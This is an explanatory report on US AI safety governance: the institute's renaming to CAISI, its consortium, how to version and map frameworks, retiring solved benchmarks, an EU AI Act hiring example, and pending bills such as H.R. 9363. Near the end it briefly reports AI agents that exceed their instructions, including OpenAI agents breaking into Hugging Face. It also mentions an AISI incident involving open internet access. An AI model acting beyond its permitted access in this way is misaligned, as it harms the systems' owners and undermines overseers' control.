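Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, directed NIST to write guidelines on AI safety and testing. It also required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty ended with it.

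The US institute survived because it was based on a separate decision by the Commerce Secretary. Its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, so they did not depend on the order either. They continued, although the centre later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's policies.

The second draft of AI 800-1, NIST's advice on preventing misuse, also remained available after the revocation. NIST had published it that same month, and the centre still listed it as a draft in June 2026. NIST also kept the institute's old announcements online and added a note to some of them explaining the renaming of June 2025. A company that had cited one of those pages in a contract could therefore still find it and see which body had taken over the work.

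Leadership was less stable. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Funding did not grow with the work. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre could benefit from more resources.

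#### The consortium

The institute's consortium of outside organisations kept "safety" in its name for almost a year after the institute dropped it. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. Its more than 280 members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting a wider purpose, which includes promoting American AI technology.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes six task groups. One shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risks, and another writes templates for documenting models and tests. A third drafts standards to submit to industry-led standards bodies. A fourth, which still covers bias, works with an intelligence research agency on the weaknesses of language models, partly so that analysts can use the models.

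NIST said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or results, so it is hard to check which work the consortium dropped.

#### From "AI" to "SI"

The order of September 2026 told US agencies to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", which it defines as the same technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Agencies do not have to change earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition and assess whether statutes should also change.

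NIST renamed its main page on the subject within a day. The page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, so NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) contains both terms. Searching only for "AI" could miss the centre's November draft on uplift, and searching only for "SI" could miss almost everything older.

A one-line definition at the start of each document would solve most of this problem. But according to the text in the Hindustan Times, the order also commits the executive branch to "not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where it applies. That could make it awkward for an agency to explain that the two words mean the same thing.

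The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the 2025 change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The testing did continue, but the reporting duty ended when the order was revoked, and the voluntary agreements only partly replaced it.

### Working methods that survive a change in the law

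An institute can keep its guidance valid when the law changes by writing the main text around outcomes. For example, "Find out whether the agent can send patient records to an outsider" remains good advice whatever happens to the law, but "Complete the assessment that the Act requires by August" could become outdated. References to statutes, dates and penalties can go in a separate annex, which staff can correct without revising the technical advice.

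Some technical advice cannot be fully separated from legal requirements. If a law requires a company to keep certain records for six months, that number affects how engineers design the system. In the main text, an institute can advise them to make the storage period adjustable, and it can put the required length in the annex.

#### Versions and dates

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, uses two-number versions. A major revision changes the first number, for example from 1.0 to 2.0, and a minor one changes the second. A table records the date and content of each change. NIST promised a formal review, with comments from the AI community, by 2028.

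The two numbers in a version such as 1.0 let a reader judge how much work an update will cause. A contract can name version 1.0 and keep the same meaning after version 2.0 appears, as long as the institute leaves the old text online.

The framework has a firmer legal basis than the US centre because Congress told NIST in 2020 to develop it. But the mandate protects only the framework's existence, so NIST can still rewrite it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

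#### Mapping one framework to another

A company that operates in several countries may have to use several frameworks that require much the same work. NIST calls a table that matches their parts a "crosswalk". In 2024, NIST and Japan's institute published crosswalks between the American framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, beginning with the main terms.

A similar table can match the American framework to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The American framework has four functions, and a simplified mapping might look like this:

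| NIST function | What it covers | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies and responsibility | Leadership |
| Map | Context and possible effects | Context of the organisation, impact assessment |
| Measure | Testing and monitoring | Performance evaluation |
| Manage | Dealing with the risks found | Risk treatment, operation |

With such a table, a company can use one test report as evidence under both frameworks and look for gaps. But requirements on the same subject may still differ. An auditor can certify a company against the ISO standard, whereas NIST offers no certificate for its framework. Neither document by itself gives a company the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives under the EU AI Act.

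Mappings also need upkeep. If an institute compared six frameworks directly with one another, it would need 15 tables:

n(n − 1)/2 = 6 × 5/2 = 15

Matching the other five frameworks to a single central one would take only five comparisons. But two requirements can each resemble the same central item and still differ from each other, so a company with a lot at stake should compare the original texts.

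#### Events that force a review

A yearly review is too slow for a field in which a new model can defeat a test within weeks of its publication. An institute can also list events that make it review a document immediately:

- a legislature adopts, amends or postpones a duty that the annex mentions;
- a government revokes or replaces an order on which the work depends;
- a serious incident reveals a danger that the guidance missed;
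- a new model reaches a capability that the advice assumed no model had.

The last of these might have helped AISI before its July 2026 incident. A written rule could have required staff to reapprove open internet access for each new generation of models.

The list of events that trigger a review needs to name a person who watches for them and set a deadline for the response. If nothing needs to change after the review, the institute can publish the review date so readers know the advice is still current.

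#### Replacing solved tests

A test loses value when the best models nearly always pass it. In the model that the US centre uses to compare abilities, a task gives the most information when the AI model has an even chance of solving it. If *p* is the chance of success, the information from one attempt is:

I = p(1 − p)

At 50%, this is 0.25. At 95%, it is 0.0475, less than a fifth as much, and at 99%, it is about 0.01. Testers would need roughly 25 attempts at the easiest of these tasks to learn as much about the model's ability as they would from one attempt at the hardest.

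Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, is already close to this point for the newest models. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, so their results differ only in time and cost.

An institute should choose a replacement before the old test stops being useful, and run both on the same models for a while. Otherwise, if scores fall because the new test is harder, readers could think the model is weaker. The old test can then serve as a quick check on less capable systems. The UK and US institutes used an older test, The Last Ones, this way on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

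### Example: a start date moves

Suppose an institute outside the EU published a page in March 2026 for employers that use AI to rank job applicants. Many of these employers recruit in the EU, so the page gave the AI Act's start date for high-risk hiring systems as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027.

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The institute should then have mentioned the proposal but kept the old date, because the existing law still applied. The European Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, but the new date did not become law until the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. An employer that stopped preparing in June would have taken the risk that the EU would not finish the procedure before 2 August.

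| Part of the page | What the institute does on 27 July |
|---|---|
| Advice to compare results for equally qualified men and women | Leaves it unchanged |
| Advice that a recruiter should review a sample of rejections | Leaves it unchanged |
| Advice to keep logs and test again after an update | Leaves it unchanged |
| Legal annex: start date | Replaces 2 August 2026 with 2 December 2027 |
| Legal annex: tools already on the market | Changes the cut-off date for the exemption |
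| Suggested timetable for preparation | Rewrites it around the new date |
| Version number | Changes 1.0 to 1.1 and records the reason |

The institute should send its readers a short notice the same day, with a link to the amending law. An employer needs to know four things:

- The AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring tools now start on 2 December 2027.
- The testing advice has not changed, because a tool can reject good applicants unfairly before that date.
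- Data protection and equality laws already apply, as does the AI Act's general ban on inferring employees' emotions at work.
- A tool on the market before the new date may remain exempt until its design changes significantly, so the employer should ask the supplier about planned changes.

A public authority needs a further warning, because it must comply by August 2030 even if the design never changes.

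An employer that has already prepared should keep its tests and records. It might delay paying for a legal assessment if the standards are not ready, but switching off its monitoring would save little money and could hide discrimination from the people responsible for stopping it.

### Can users keep up with constant revision?

Companies could reasonably complain that they cannot follow guidance that keeps changing. A large developer can employ people to read every update, but a small deployer may have one manager who handles AI among several other duties. By the time that manager has trained staff on version 1.2, the institute may have published version 1.4.

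An institute can reduce this burden by publishing ordinary changes together on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year. It can give users six months to start following a major version. It should still issue urgent warnings at once, but explain in each one what the reader should do that day. In the hiring example, most employers would only have to change a date in their plans.

Frequent revisions to the tests cause less trouble, since few deployers run a cyber range. The people who run them need new versions often, because an old range may no longer show how dangerous the newest model is.

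Leaving guidance unfinished, as NIST has with AI 800-1, also makes compliance harder. A company may hesitate to put a draft into a contract when the next draft could change its meaning. A final text with a scheduled revision would probably be easier to use.

These measures cannot resolve a real conflict between a company's legal duties. If one country requires the company to keep an agent's logs and another requires it to delete them, a mapping can reveal the conflict, but only the two governments can remove it.

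### A statute or an administrative decision?

Protecting an institute from closure takes a law that a new minister cannot cancel, not just better working methods. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued at a House hearing in early 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to create a new agency. Kratsios agreed that CAISI should have a statutory basis, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

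A statute can also make funding more predictable. It usually authorises an amount for several years, which helps the centre plan, although Congress must still approve the money each year. People may be more willing to join a body they expect to exist after the next election.

An administrative mandate is easier to change than one set by statute, and that is sometimes useful. The US centre added classified testing and assessments of Chinese models without waiting for Congress. But the same freedom let the Commerce Secretary give it the task of opposing foreign regulation.

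Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a fixed mandate with some room to adapt. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the centre to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers within 180 days and update it when the director considers it appropriate. Congress would not have to amend a compute threshold to keep the definition current, but the bill sets no deadline for later updates.

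The bill would keep testing voluntary and give the centre no power to make or enforce rules. Federal, state and local governments could not use information a developer shared with the centre to regulate that developer's related activity, which puts developers' candour ahead of enforcement. The director could choose whether to publish evaluations.

The bill's list of threats shows how quickly legal details become outdated. The text of 22 June 2026 lists seven threats, including jailbreaks, data leaks and tampering with a model, but does not include agents that exceed their instructions. Three weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The omission would probably do little harm, because the list only gives examples and the director could take other necessary action.

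The centre would also get its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although the bill's entry for the table of contents still uses the 2025 name.

### The bills in Congress

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the centre's current funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 technical experts the centre could hire under special pay rules.

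Several other bills would affect the centre or its work:

| Proposal | Effect | Last reported step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Statutory basis, $20 million a year, expiry after five years | Committee approval on 25 June |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Statutory basis, with new test facilities and work on standards | Introduction on 26 February |
| American Leadership in AI Act (House) | A section on the centre within a package of more than 20 earlier proposals | Introduction on 27 April |
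| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Statutory basis, $100 million a year for three years | Publication of the draft in June |
| American AI Security Act (House) | Mandatory testing before release, by the NSA | Introduction on 10 November |

The Senate bill goes further than H.R. 9363 on technical work. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the bill would require NIST to develop tools for detecting synthetic content and teams that attack and defend AI systems. In 2024, committees in both houses advanced bills to authorise the institute, but the two versions differed considerably, according to FedScoop, and neither became law.

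The American AI Security Act would give the most important tests to the NSA instead of the US centre. Developers would have to let the NSA examine covered models for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. They could release a model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The US centre could continue its voluntary work, but developers might see less reason to submit the same model to a second tester.

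The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in November that Obernolte hoped to pass a bill from the summer before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The report did not name the bill, but the $100 million a year it described for the centre matches the June draft. Bills that have not passed by 3 January expire, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

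The effort could continue under the coming Democratic majority. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million amendment. Even if H.R. 9363 passed, Congress would have to return to the question, because the centre's legal basis would expire after five years. A centre established by law on 2 January 2027 would lose that basis on 2 January 2032, almost nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money.
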